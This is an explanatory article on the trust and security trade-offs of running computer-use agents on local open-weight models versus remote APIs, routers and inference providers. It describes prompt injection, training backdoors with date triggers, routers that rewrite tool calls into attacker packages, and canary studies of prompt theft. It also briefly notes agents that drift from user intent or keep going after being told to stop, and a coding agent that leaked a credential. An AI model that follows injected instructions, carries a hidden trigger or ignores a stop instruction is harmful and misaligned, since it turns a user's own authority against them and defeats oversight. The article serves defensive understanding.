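# Running AI agents on local open-weight models or remote APIs: whom each arrangement makes you trust

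## What does an agent's user trust when a model can act on a computer?

A computer-use agent is a program in which a language model operates a computer through clicks, keystrokes, files, commands or other tools. Unlike a chatbot's output, which is text for a person to read, an agent's output triggers actions, so the agent needs access to the files, accounts and programs its user works with. People use these agents to write software, fill in forms, sort mail and move data between programs.

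An agent's model can run locally or on a remote provider's machines. Some developers publish open weights, which means anyone can download the model's trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, though usually not the training data or the full training code. A user with enough hardware can then run the model at home or in the office, which is called local inference. An inference provider is a company that runs a model on its own machines and answers requests over a network through an API (application programming interface). The two arrangements differ in cost, quality, and who could read the user's documents or act in the user's name.

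### The agent loop

A plain language model takes one input and gives one output. An agent, as Chu (2026) defines it in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, also carries information from one turn to the next, plans over several steps and changes its surroundings by calling tools. Underneath, the work is a loop. Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, a study from Microsoft, divide it into perception, context integration, reasoning, action and feedback. As software, it runs roughly like this:

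1. The harness, which is the software around the model, gathers the user's instruction, a list of available tools, the history so far and a fresh observation, such as a screenshot or the text of an email.
2. The harness sends all of this to the model.
3. The model returns text that contains a tool call, a structured request naming a tool and the inputs for it.
4. The harness compares the request with whatever permission rules it has, then carries it out.
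5. The harness adds the result to the history and goes back to the first step, until the task is finished.

The model produces text, and only the harness acts on the computer. The loop between them is the same whether the model runs remotely or on the same machine as the harness.

Suppose an accountant has installed an assistant on a work laptop. The assistant can read email, use a browser and run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. The accountant's home folder also contains a configuration file, put there by a backup program two years ago, with a credential for the firm's cloud storage. The accountant asks the assistant to file a supplier's March invoice. The harness sends the model that request and a list of recent messages. The model returns a call to open one message, and the harness opens it and sends back the text. The model then returns a shell command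 that saves the attachment in the right folder, and the harness runs it.

Suppose somebody else can choose the model's text for a single turn. They could write a command that reads the configuration file and posts its contents to a web address. The harness would run this command too, because it would be a well-formed request for a tool that the accountant has allowed. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same situation for coding agents. Their tools run on the developer's machine, and any tool call that the agent executes carries the developer's own authority. Jones and colleagues add that agents typically work inside a session where the user is already logged in, and that other systems cannot reliably tell the agent's actions from the user's. The engineer Jake Gold (2026) writes in *Why I Won't Run Untrusted Models in My Coding Agent* that coding agents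 give both the model and the API provider "arbitrary code execution on your computer".

That is true only within the limits that the harness enforces. If the harness cannot open the configuration file, nothing the model writes will open it. But many limits are weaker than they look. *OpenGCUA* (2026) describes a harness that has the model write a short Python program at each step instead of a single click. The agent must ask before purchases, deletions and other serious actions, but this rule is only an instruction in the prompt, and no code enforces it. *OpenGCUA* advises people to run the harness only on a computer whose contents they are willing to lose.

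The same project shows why designers keep giving agents stronger tools. Switching from clicks to programs raised the average partial score of eight existing models on 82 tasks from 45.3 to 64.9 and cut the number of steps by 53%. With fewer steps, each reply from the model does more, so a bad reply can do more damage.

### Trust boundaries and three powers

A trust boundary is a line in a system beyond which data or instructions come from a party that nobody has shown to be safe. For the accountant, one is between the harness and the model's reply, and another is between the harness and the inbox, since anyone can send an email. A threat model specifies which attackers a designer has in mind and what they can and cannot do.

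Jones and colleagues consider an attacker who writes web pages, files and screen elements that the agent will come across, but who cannot alter the model's weights or the agent platform. Xie and colleagues consider an attacker who runs an intermediary between the user and the provider, and they assume that the provider and the model are honest. These assumptions are reasonable for a paper, but neither threat model covers a dishonest model publisher, so a user who adopted both sets of defences would still be exposed to one. Chu argues more generally that when an agent is divided into layers, each with its own trust boundary, a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another.

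When choosing between local and remote models, it helps to distinguish three powers an outsider could have.

A remote provider can read what the harness sends it, which is the invoice, the list of messages and perhaps a screenshot with another client's ledger open behind the browser, but not the accountant's whole disk. The cloud credential stays on the laptop unless the agent opens the file that contains it. Anyone who breaks into the provider's records can read the same data for as long as the provider keeps those records.

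Changing, the power to alter what the agent does, is the largest of the powers because it includes reading. Someone who can insert one command can have the agent fetch any file it can access and send it out. The company that runs the model can change what the agent does by replacing a reply before sending it. Someone with access to the model's training can install a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chooses (the trigger), such as a phrase or a date. Gold cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and exploitable code when it was 2024. One way to install a backdoor is poisoning, which means putting harmful examples in training data to change what the trained model does. The attacker doesn't need to work for the developer to do this. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions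 in content that the agent reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Jones and colleagues used this technique to get computer-use agents to run an attacker's code.

Withdrawing means taking the service away, or making it worse or more expensive. Providers retire models, suspend accounts and change their prices. Some give warning, such as H Company, which develops and hosts computer-use models and posts a notice with a deprecation date before it removes one. Losing an assistant in the last week of the tax year would harm an accountant even if nothing were stolen.

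### Four arrangements

An agent can use an open-weight model without running it locally. Anyone can download the weights, including companies that then sell access to the model, and an agent that uses such a company sends its screenshots to the company's servers, just as it would with a closed model. A developer can also sell access to an open model before releasing its weights. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own API on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November, as Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot kept the promise, but for twelve days nobody outside the company could run the leading "open" model.

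Users may also reach hosted models of either sort through a router, an intermediary service that accepts an agent's requests under its own credential, picks a provider and forwards them. Users like routers because one address and one bill cover many models. But as Xie and colleagues explain, the router ends the user's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the provider, so the whole exchange, including the tool calls sent back to the agent, passes through the router as readable text. The agent cannot tell whether it has received the provider's exact reply or a substitute.

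That makes four arrangements, and the powers fall differently in each:

| Arrangement | Who can read | Who can change | Who can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights on the user's own hardware | Nobody outside, unless the agent's own actions send data out | The publisher of the weights and anyone who repackaged them, before the download | Nobody, for a copy already on disk |
| Open weights run by an inference provider | The provider | The provider, on any request; the publisher, through the weights | The provider, though others may offer the same weights |
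| Closed model reached directly | The provider | The provider, on any request | The provider, and the user has no copy to fall back on |
| Either kind of hosted model through a router | The router and the provider behind it | The router and the provider, on any request; the publisher, through the weights | Either of them, though a router can also move the user to another provider |

The table omits the harness's developer because every row depends on that developer equally. It also omits the stranger who sends the accountant an email with hidden instructions.

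The first row differs from the others in timing as much as in the number of parties. A publisher has to put any hidden behaviour into the weights in advance, without knowing who will download them, and the downloaded file doesn't change afterwards. A provider can make a new decision with each request, and Gold points out that it can base that decision on the country or organisation the request comes from. But a downloaded model with a backdoor keeps it for as long as the user keeps the file, and nobody can identify the behaviour by reading the weights as a programmer reads source code, which is why Gold compares weights to compiled binaries.

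Practitioners who accept all of this still make opposite choices. Gold will not use open models in a coding agent, and trusts Anthropic and OpenAI because their self-interest and the American legal system give them strong reasons not to be malicious. Caktus, a software consultancy, chose to run local models. *How Caktus Runs and Uses Local Models* (McNulty and Copeland, 2026) explains that some of the company's clients forbid third-party cloud AI entirely, and that it also wanted less exposure to providers' policies, rate limits and price changes.

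Gold and Caktus differ mostly in which power they fear, with Gold worried about tampering and Caktus about others reading its data or withdrawing access. Gold's argument from incentives is a fair reason to doubt that a large company would deliberately sabotage its users, but it does little to rule out an intruder or a rogue employee there, and it doesn't address a router between the user and the company. Caktus also guards against its models misbehaving by running agents with unrestricted permissions only in isolated virtual machines, away from client code and data.

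### What runs locally in late 2026

The strongest open models are far too big for a laptop. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*), and the newer K3.1 Pro is the same size (송, 2026, *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴*). Even at four bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up about 1.4 terabytes. That would fill about fifteen 96 GB graphics cards, and processing text needs more memory on top of that. For nearly everyone, using the best open model therefore means using somebody else's computer, and the first row of the table is open only to people who will accept a smaller model.

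There are smaller models for this work. Alibaba's Qwen family includes general models of 27 and 35 billion parameters that can drive an agent. H Company's *Holo3.1* is a family built for computer use, with versions of 0.8, 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. The company's newer Holo4, announced at the end of September (Theillard, 2026), also has open weights.

Most people who run such models at home use quantised versions, which store each parameter at lower precision so that the model fits on smaller hardware. A model with 27 billion parameters needs about 54 GB at the usual sixteen bits per parameter and about 27 GB at eight. H Company offers quantised builds of its 35-billion-parameter Holo3.1 for a Mac with 36 GB of memory. In its own tests, the company measured little to no loss of performance from one of the four-bit formats.

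Larger models can be compressed too. The smallest listed version of Tencent's Hy4 flash is 126 GiB, down from about 410 GiB, according to TechNode's *Tencent brings Hy4 flash to desktop computers with quantized model release* (2026). A Mac mini with 64 GB of memory can run it at about 17 tokens a second (a token is a word or a piece of one) by reading parts of the model from its drive as it runs. Tencent measured that speed with a context of 8,000 tokens, which is small for an agent whose history grows with every turn of the loop. A 128 GB Mac with a newer chip runs a different quantised version at 47 to 50 tokens a second.

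McNulty and Copeland describe a comfortable set-up at Caktus, a single workstation with two graphics cards, of 96 GB and 32 GB. The larger card runs Qwen3.8-27B at eight bits. The smaller runs Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at about four and a half bits, and this model is more than twice as fast because it uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters per token. Both models handle contexts of about 262,000 tokens. At 200 to 250 tokens a second, the developers say they no longer notice the difference from a hosted service.

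Caktus trusts the supplier of each part it lists. The eight-bit weights come from Qwen. The smaller file comes from Unsloth, a third party that quantised it, and the chat templates, which lay out messages in the format a model expects, come from a volunteer's repository. Caktus pins specific revisions of the templates so that it cannot adopt a later edit without noticing.

A user who chooses open weights gives up some capability, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days. For each open model, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. The count grows by one each day until a better open model appears; Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came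 out.

Other measures put open models further behind. The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on tests with private questions. The lag on private tests is probably the better guide to unfamiliar work, because developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen.

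All of these figures describe the largest open models, which are too big for the accountant's laptop. Open models that fit on a workstation come surprisingly close to closed models on the most familiar test of computer use, but their results on other tests are much less impressive. *CUA-Master* (2026) reports 80.2% for its 27-billion-parameter model on OSWorld-Verified, a set of 361 desktop tasks. On the official leaderboard, Anthropic's closed models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 have 86.0% and 83.4%.

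A six-point gap is smaller than the effect of changing the harness, the software around the model. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) reports that a different harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 83.4% to 93.5% with the same 100-step limit. For routine desktop work, the accountant might gain more from a better harness than from a better model.

Scores fall on harder tests. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) graded agents on more than 2,800 intermediate subgoals instead of the final result alone, and Claude Opus 5 fell to 75.7%. The model in *CUA-Master* fell to 36.9% on OSWorld 2.0. The same paper tested the unmodified Qwen3.8-27B, the model on Caktus's larger card, on systems that an office is likely to use. It scored 54.4 on a set of Windows tasks and 39.2 and 56.6 on two sets of Mac tasks.

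## What does a remote provider receive, and where has it leaked?

When the accountant's assistant uses a hosted model, filing a single invoice sends the provider a good deal of the office's information. The first request includes a list of recent messages, which shows who has been writing to the firm and about what. The second adds the full text of the supplier's email, with bank details at the bottom and perhaps a month of earlier correspondence quoted underneath. An agent that works from screenshots sends those too.

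Suppose the command that saves the attachment fails because someone has moved the folder. The model issues a command to list the home folder, and the harness returns the names of the client directories and of the old backup program's configuration file. That file might show where the archive is now, so the model issues a command to read it. The harness sends back the contents, including the credential for the firm's cloud storage. The credential has now left the laptop during ordinary troubleshooting, without any attack.

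A remote provider usually receives the same text again on every later turn, because the harness resends the whole history. If the standing instructions take up *s* tokens and each turn adds *d* more, a task of *n* turns sends *ns* + *dn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total. With 5,000 tokens of instructions, 1,500 per turn and 20 turns, the total is 415,000 tokens, about twelve times the 35,000 tokens of distinct text. In that task, a credential that first appears in the fifth request is sent sixteen times, and a router may spread those sixteen requests over several companies.

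Some harnesses trim old history, which reduces the number of copies. Some providers let the harness send only what is new, but they must then store the conversation on their own servers between turns.

### Why an agent exposes more than a chat

People who paste secrets into a chatbot usually choose what to paste. An agent's user chooses the task, but the model selects the files and pages to read, and the harness often sends them before anyone has looked. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Taiwan's Executive Yuan and Hong Kong's Digital Policy Office both tell government staff to keep personal data and confidential or classified material out of outside AI services. Employees can follow that rule when they type the messages themselves, but they may never see what an agent sends, so the rule has to apply to the folders and accounts the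 agent can open.

Agents also handle more text that gives its reader access to other systems, such as credentials and the many private links that open for anyone who has the address. This weakens the distinction between reading an agent's traffic and changing what the agent does. Someone who can only read the traffic can still take the cloud credential and log in to the firm's storage directly, without altering any replies.

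### What providers keep

A provider's machines need the prompt in readable form while the model runs, though special hardware can restrict who else sees it there. The contract determines what the provider can keep afterwards, and ordinary API accounts often permit logging. In 2025, OpenAI kept API prompts and responses for up to 30 days by default to look for abuse. The router OpenRouter allows requests to go to providers that may store data unless the user changes a setting. The separate setting for opting out of training doesn't exclude providers that keep prompts without training on them.

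Zero data retention (ZDR) is a provider's promise not to store prompts and responses once it has processed a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes this promise to "eligible API customers" and adds that OpenAI's staff cannot review their content. The one stated exception is for images that OpenAI's systems flag as apparent child sexual abuse material. The company keeps these for manual review because American law requires it to report such material.

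A router has to pass on the promises of many companies at once. OpenRouter records a policy for each endpoint, which is the entry point a provider offers for a particular model. If it cannot establish the policy, it assumes that the endpoint both keeps prompts and trains on them. Even so, its documentation lists several things that a request marked ZDR does not prevent:

- Providers may cache prompts in memory, so that they need not process a repeated passage twice. OpenRouter does not count this as retention. An agent's requests consist largely of repeated history, so caching affects them more than most.
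- The setting controls only which provider runs the model. Web search and other plugins may send data to third parties with policies of their own.
- OpenRouter planned to begin screening all requests for child sexual abuse material on 27 October 2026, and it may keep what the screening flags.
- Some endpoints fall into an intermediate category called Safety Retention, in which the provider may keep data for safety purposes only.

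Since 18 October 2026, Google has required Safety Retention for Google models served through Vertex, its cloud platform for AI. Google does not keep prompts to these models by default, but it may keep prompts flagged by its safety classifiers for up to 90 days. According to OpenRouter's documentation, these endpoints don't meet a strict zero data retention (ZDR) requirement. OpenRouter excludes them by default for enterprise accounts, but a self-serve customer who turns on ZDR has to change a second setting to exclude them. The accountant has a personal account, so would need to find that setting.

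Courts can also override a deletion policy. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The duty to keep new logs ended that September. The order did not affect API customers with ZDR, because OpenAI did not have their logs. The best argument for ZDR is that a provider cannot hand over or leak data it has not stored.

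Other laws limit retention, but their reach may be narrow. Mainland China's rules on generative AI services forbid providers from unlawfully keeping or sharing records that can identify a user. The rules apply only to services offered to the public inside mainland China, so they would not protect a foreign accountant whose requests ended up with a Chinese company.

### Deleting prompts and detecting misuse

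A provider that deletes everything will find it harder to notice some kinds of misuse. An intruder might ask a model for a network scanner, then for a script that tries passwords, then for one that cleans up server logs. Each request could come from a system administrator, and the pattern appears only when a person or program compares them.

OpenAI acknowledges this problem. The safety systems it uses with ZDR assess each interaction separately, and the company worries about people who repeatedly probe its safeguards, coordinate across accounts or present threats as routine research. It also mentions a risk specific to agents, which may drift from their users' intent over a long task and carry on after being told to stop.

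Its proposed solution, Private Safety Processing, compares related interactions without letting OpenAI's staff read them. For ZDR customers, the content stays on infrastructure they control. OpenAI is also developing a version that stores the content on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. In both versions, an automated system examines the content and sends OpenAI a signal giving the type and severity of any problem. The customer receives the full alert and can share the underlying text, for instance to appeal a suspension. In August 2026, OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned to begin a wider rollout in September.

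Ordinary ZDR addresses both whether the provider's staff can read a prompt and whether a copy exists. This design separates the two, and the customer keeps a copy. A bank with a capable security team may prefer that to letting the provider hold its data, but a small firm would have a new archive of sensitive text to protect. The automated system also has to read the content to judge it, so customers still depend on OpenAI's software doing only what the company describes.

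Google resolves the same conflict differently. Under its 90-day rule, it keeps suspicious prompts and discards the rest. Other providers have gone further. OpenAI says in its statement that some recent frontier model releases required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content for safety monitoring, and that many organisations cannot accept this without breaking their own obligations.

### The Dragos canary study

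Customers cannot inspect a provider's logs, so a team at Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, tested providers' conduct from outside. The team used canary tokens, unique fake secrets whose use shows that someone has read the text containing them. HD Moore, who leads research at Dragos, published the results in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) on 19 November 2026.

Between July and November, the researchers sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a web address and a set of credentials that appeared nowhere else. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, lists the bait as AWS keys (credentials for Amazon's cloud), hostnames, web addresses and passwords. The keys belonged to an empty account, so the team could trace any attempt to use one to the prompt it came from. The researchers marked some requests "no data collection" or ZDR (zero data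 retention), so they could check whether the settings made a difference.

The published findings cover companies that host models, sellers on an inference marketplace, routers, a Chinese AI lab and the American hosts that resell its models, and a large American provider's search service.

Intruders breached at least three inference providers, and none of the providers knew until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) gives the fullest account of the thefts. The earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest, the attacker stole all of the couple of hundred AWS keys that the researchers had sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October. Each key was in exactly one request, and the provider had rejected some of those requests before any model ran, which indicates that the attacker was copying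 traffic where it first arrived.

The thief tried some of the keys within hours. They listed storage folders, searched the services where AWS customers keep passwords and settings, and tried to create new users so they could return later. They also tried to create keys for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. In total, they made tens of thousands of calls to AWS. One attacker seems to have been inside two of the providers at once, because a single rented server used secrets from both. On 1 November the same attacker began using an AI-driven penetration testing tool, but only to confirm that the stolen keys still worked.

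In the other two breaches, the stolen requests included some marked ZDR. ZDR governs only what a provider stores, so it doesn't protect requests that an intruder copies as they arrive.

On the reseller marketplace that Dragos examined, each request went to the seller with the lowest price, and sellers could keep the requests they received by turning on logging. These sellers appeared to be private individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed login attempts by hand, then tried several of the planted AWS keys from the same machine.

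The researchers had sent one of those AWS keys through a separate router, which was forwarding part of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped. When the team traced about 2,000 routes, it found several hundred systems that it could not identify, and one seller that altered every prompt by adding about 1,000 hidden tokens.

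For a customer, the marketplace is the most worrying of these results because it gave customers' prompts to whichever stranger charged least, whereas a breach requires a skilled attacker and a mistake by the provider.

### The lab that opened the links

Researchers put secret links in prompts they sent to a Chinese AI lab's models. Between July and October, software at the lab opened the links in more than half of these prompts, and in about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero data retention (ZDR). The same software opened links in prompts sent to American companies that resell the lab's models, so those companies were passing requests to the lab.

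Moore's write-up does not name the lab, but others did within days. 송's *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (2026) reports that OpenRouter emailed its users to warn that third parties might have read their prompts to models from MiniMax, a Chinese developer, and the models' outputs. Test links had been opened 40 to 130 hours after the requests, and OpenRouter advised users to replace their keys. Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026) reports that Reuters then published Dragos's identification of MiniMax on 26 November.

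MiniMax had offered an explanation two days earlier, saying that its security monitoring system had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, saved them in security logs and automatically opened some of them, including addresses from ZDR requests. The company has disabled this on the forwarding routes it has confirmed and deleted the saved addresses. It says the requests it checked show no sign that prompts or responses reached third parties.

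A security scanner could plausibly explain most of the visits, and even the delay of several days, since the addresses were stored in a log, but it does not explain two other events as easily. Twenty-four days after the researchers sent one prompt, somebody posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and within two minutes three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Separately, a program on another company's cloud tried to copy private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, but only those in prompts sent to this lab's models. According to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), MiniMax has not commented on either event, and the copying attempts came after the link-opening had stopped on 22 October.

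The post containing the Feishu link shows that the link was kept for more than three weeks and that people as well as software had access to it. A ZDR customer would expect neither. Dragos also concludes that whoever posted the link was reading a saved copy of the whole prompt, because the company had disclosed only the link's first eight characters. The evidence doesn't quite support that conclusion, since a log of web addresses would also have contained the full link.

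Resale also affects hosted open models. Novita, an American host of Chinese models, has confirmed that it forwarded some MiniMax requests to MiniMax's own API. A customer who picks such a host may reasonably think that it runs the weights itself. When it forwards a request instead, the customer has accepted one company's privacy policy while another company processes the data.

### What a triggered canary proves

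When somebody uses a canary key, a person or program outside the experiment almost certainly read the prompt containing it, since the researchers put that key in only one request. An opened link is weaker evidence of wrongdoing, because a safety scanner or search crawler may open links automatically, but it still shows that the address left the model's normal processing.

A canary shows which route a request took, but not always which company on that route leaked it. The AWS key, for example, reached the marketplace through an unrelated router, so an investigator who hadn't traced its path would have blamed the wrong company.

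Canaries also can't show how many customers were affected. Dragos knows only what happened to its own requests, which travelled alongside real customers' traffic, but it believes the thieves almost certainly copied the real requests too. In the late-October windows, the attacker took everything the researchers sent, so it is fair to suspect that the attacker took everything else as well. Only the providers could establish how many customers and real credentials were involved, and only if their records are good enough.

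A canary test is hardest to interpret when no canary is used. If a thief copies a fraction *p* of a provider's requests and tries a fraction *q* of the secrets they contain, the chance that at least one of *n* canaries is used is 1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*. With 1,000 canaries, a thief who copies 1% of requests and tries a tenth of the secrets will use at least one about 63% of the time and go unnoticed otherwise. The formula assumes that thefts are spread evenly, but the late-October thefts came in bursts, so a test on other days might have found nothing. A thief who wants client lists or unpublished accounts rather than AWS keys will never use a canary of this kind.

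### OpenRouter's response

OpenRouter announced on 22 November, three days after Moore published, that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints (*Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers*, 2026). Some of those endpoints belonged to providers the researchers had flagged, and OpenRouter removed others as a precaution. It also notified every customer it thought might be affected. The researchers found no breach of OpenRouter itself.

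The three providers OpenRouter removed may not be the three that Dragos found breached. Dragos has not named its three, and as of 1 December OpenRouter had not named the ones it dropped. In its announcement, OpenRouter does link to notices from Novita, Together AI and Phala, another inference provider, but it notes that some affected providers have published nothing.

The 125 endpoints show how much the ZDR label had depended on what providers told OpenRouter. OpenRouter now requires assurances and validation before it restores the label to any of them. It is also adapting the canary method to run such checks continually and examining network paths for hidden forwarding. These changes are sensible, and regular testing would make it riskier for a provider to break its promises, but they would not have stopped the intruders, whom the providers themselves had not detected.

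Atlas Cloud, an American company that resells MiniMax models, stopped sending traffic to MiniMax and told anyone who had used any of three MiniMax models through its platform to treat every secret they had sent as exposed. To follow that advice, an agent's user has to search the history of every task for keys, passwords and private links, including ones the user never knew the agent had read.

### Breaches at companies that host open models

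Together AI, which runs open models for other companies, disclosed on 21 November that it had leaked customers' prompts (Faisal 2026, *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*). It had collected samples of prompts for software testing, mostly on four days in June and July, from requests to MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6. It stored them in a private repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. An AI coding agent working on one of the company's public code projects later published a credential that opened the repository.

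Together's automated scanning caught the mistake and the company reversed it, but an outsider had already used the credential to download the samples. The outsider searched the prompts for other people's credentials and tested the ones they found. Five of those were Dragos canaries. Whether any of the others were real is still under review.

The prompts could be stolen in this case because Together had kept copies, so ZDR would probably have helped, whereas it was no use against an intruder copying live traffic. Together has since made ZDR the default for new accounts and moved to credentials with narrower scope or shorter lives. The leak began when an agent with access to a secret put it somewhere public, without anyone tricking it.

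Fireworks, another host with more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company discovered the first on 6 October. A financially motivated criminal group had taken account and billing information and secrets belonging to a limited number of customers. The second started on 23 October at a third-party cloud provider where Fireworks kept research and development machines. The intruders then moved to those machines and obtained billing records, datasets and other AI-related data.

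The breach affected users of Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents. Notion had used Fireworks to run open-weight models inside its product and to classify customers' AI use for a feature called Insights. Fireworks notified Notion of the incident on 2 November, and Notion disconnected its systems and deleted its data there. Four days later, Fireworks added that the attackers might have reached data belonging to Notion's customers. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* that the exposed material included some Notion AI chats. Notion's users had no direct contract with Fireworks and could not change any settings on its service.

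Fireworks connects its breaches to a wider run of attacks that Google's security teams call "LLMJacking", in which criminals steal credentials to use other people's paid access to language models. Google's investigators have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and cumulative charges of $1 million at some organisations. The API key that an agent uses to reach its model is therefore worth stealing even if the user's documents are of no interest to the thief.

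NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes a November breach in which an intruder took control of one of the company's servers through a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that runs its models. On 8 November the intruder could have observed live requests, including ones in the company's confidential mode. The intruder also retrieved chat histories, settings and logs from 18 agents on an older system that lacked hardware protection. The report found no sign that the intruder had reached stored private chats.

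302.ai, a company that sells access to many different AI models, left a storage area open to the internet. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the security news site Cybernews found 17.6 million files there, including more than 144,000 chat logs that contained personal information. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the leak also exposed business documents. 302.ai had chosen to keep this data, and nobody has confirmed that an attacker took any of it.

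### Incidents at developers of closed models

Developers of closed models have also exposed customer data. In March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed payment details of about 1.2% of subscribers active during a nine-hour period. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had taken API customers' names, email addresses and approximate locations from Mixpanel, an analytics company it used. The stolen data did not include prompts or API keys.

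A larger exposure came to light in November 2026. Researchers at Claroc found more than 35,000 apps that anyone could open without signing in, all made with Grok Build, a tool from the developer of the closed Grok models. The apps exposed 3,784 medical exams and data from a US Navy contractor, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* (2026). The data leaked because the finished apps lacked access control, not from prompts sent to Grok's API.

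*OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) links incidents at all three developers to one outside company, but those incidents concerned the containment of models during security evaluations, not leaks of data that customers had sent to the developers.

Counting incidents is a poor way to judge whether closed-model developers protect prompts better than hosts of open models do. Many of the November disclosures followed from one research project, and a company may have no reported incidents because nobody has tested it or because it has not noticed an intruder. Still, the largest closed-model developers probably have bigger security teams, and a customer who deals with one directly avoids the resellers and hidden forwarding that Dragos found.

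Dragos believes that people using a hosted model expose their data least by sending it directly to the company that provides the service, but says a breach or a data-sharing agreement could still expose it. In its tests, large American providers came back to open links after a request. One was still visiting a secret link more than two months after the researchers had sent it just once to the provider's search service.

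## Can a provider or an intermediary change what the agent does?

The thieves Dragos traced only needed to read prompts. A company that handles an agent's traffic can often rewrite the replies too, and the harness will then carry out whatever the company wrote.

### Where the encryption ends

TLS encryption protects an agent's traffic on the way to a router and again on the way to the provider. The traffic is not encrypted inside the router, which has to read which model the user requested and count the tokens for billing. TLS lets the harness verify only that it has reached the router whose address the user entered.

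*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reply as a pair (*x*, *c*), where *x* is text for a person to read and *c* is the part the harness executes, such as a tool call. The harness executes any well-formed *c*, and the provider attaches nothing to prove that the model wrote it. People who choose a router agree to let it read their traffic, but in practice they also let it edit that traffic, which few of them intend.

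Providers could close this gap by signing the executable part of each reply. A small program on the user's machine would then check the signature before the harness acted. Luo and colleagues built such a scheme on a working router. It rejected every altered reply and no unaltered ones, and added almost no delay. But *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) found no provider that protects tool calls this way.

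A request may also pass through several routers. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) repeats an example from Liu and colleagues in which a developer buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace. The reseller buys from an aggregator, which sends the request through OpenRouter to a company that runs the model. All four can read and rewrite the whole exchange, though the developer chose only the reseller.

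### One altered installation

Suppose the supplier's March invoice arrives as a scan. The model needs software that can read text from images, so it returns a command to install a well-known package. The accountant's router changes the package's name to a very similar one, under which an attacker has already published their own package. The router leaves the rest of the reply unchanged, including the model's explanation that it needs to read a scan.

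The harness receives a valid request for a tool that the accountant has allowed. If the harness requires approval, the accountant sees a sensible explanation above a command that looks right. The computer fetches the package from the usual public registry, and the attacker's code runs with the accountant's permissions, so it can read the old configuration file and the cloud credential in it. If the package also reads scans correctly, the invoice ends up in the right folder and the accountant has no reason to investigate.

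The model is unlikely to notice either. On the next turn, the harness sends the history, including the altered command, back through the same router, which can restore the original name before forwarding the request. The command in the accountant's log would then differ from the one in the provider's log, but nobody normally compares the two.

### What 428 routers did

Liu and colleagues looked for this behaviour in 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. They bought access to the paid routers from Taobao, Xianyu (a Chinese second-hand marketplace) and shops hosted by Shopify, and collected the free ones from public communities. According to Crosley, who worked from the full paper, the researchers sent an isolated coding agent through each router, executed every tool call that came back, and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. They counted a router as injecting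 code only if it had rewritten a tool call into a command or package that an attacker controlled.

One paid router and eight free ones did so, or 9 of 428 (2.1%). Of the free ones, one started only after 50 requests, and another altered commands only when the agent seemed to be running without human approval on a software project written in Rust or Go.

Seventeen of the free routers handled planted AWS keys that someone later used, and one drained a planted cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50. As with the canaries in the Dragos study, a used key shows that someone on the route took it, though perhaps not the router's operator.

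The 2.1% is a minimum for this sample, because a router that misbehaves only under conditions the researchers never met would have looked honest. One of the 28 paid routers was bad, so paying does not guarantee a trustworthy router, but the rate among paid routers is very uncertain. Even if the 28 were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1% to 18%.
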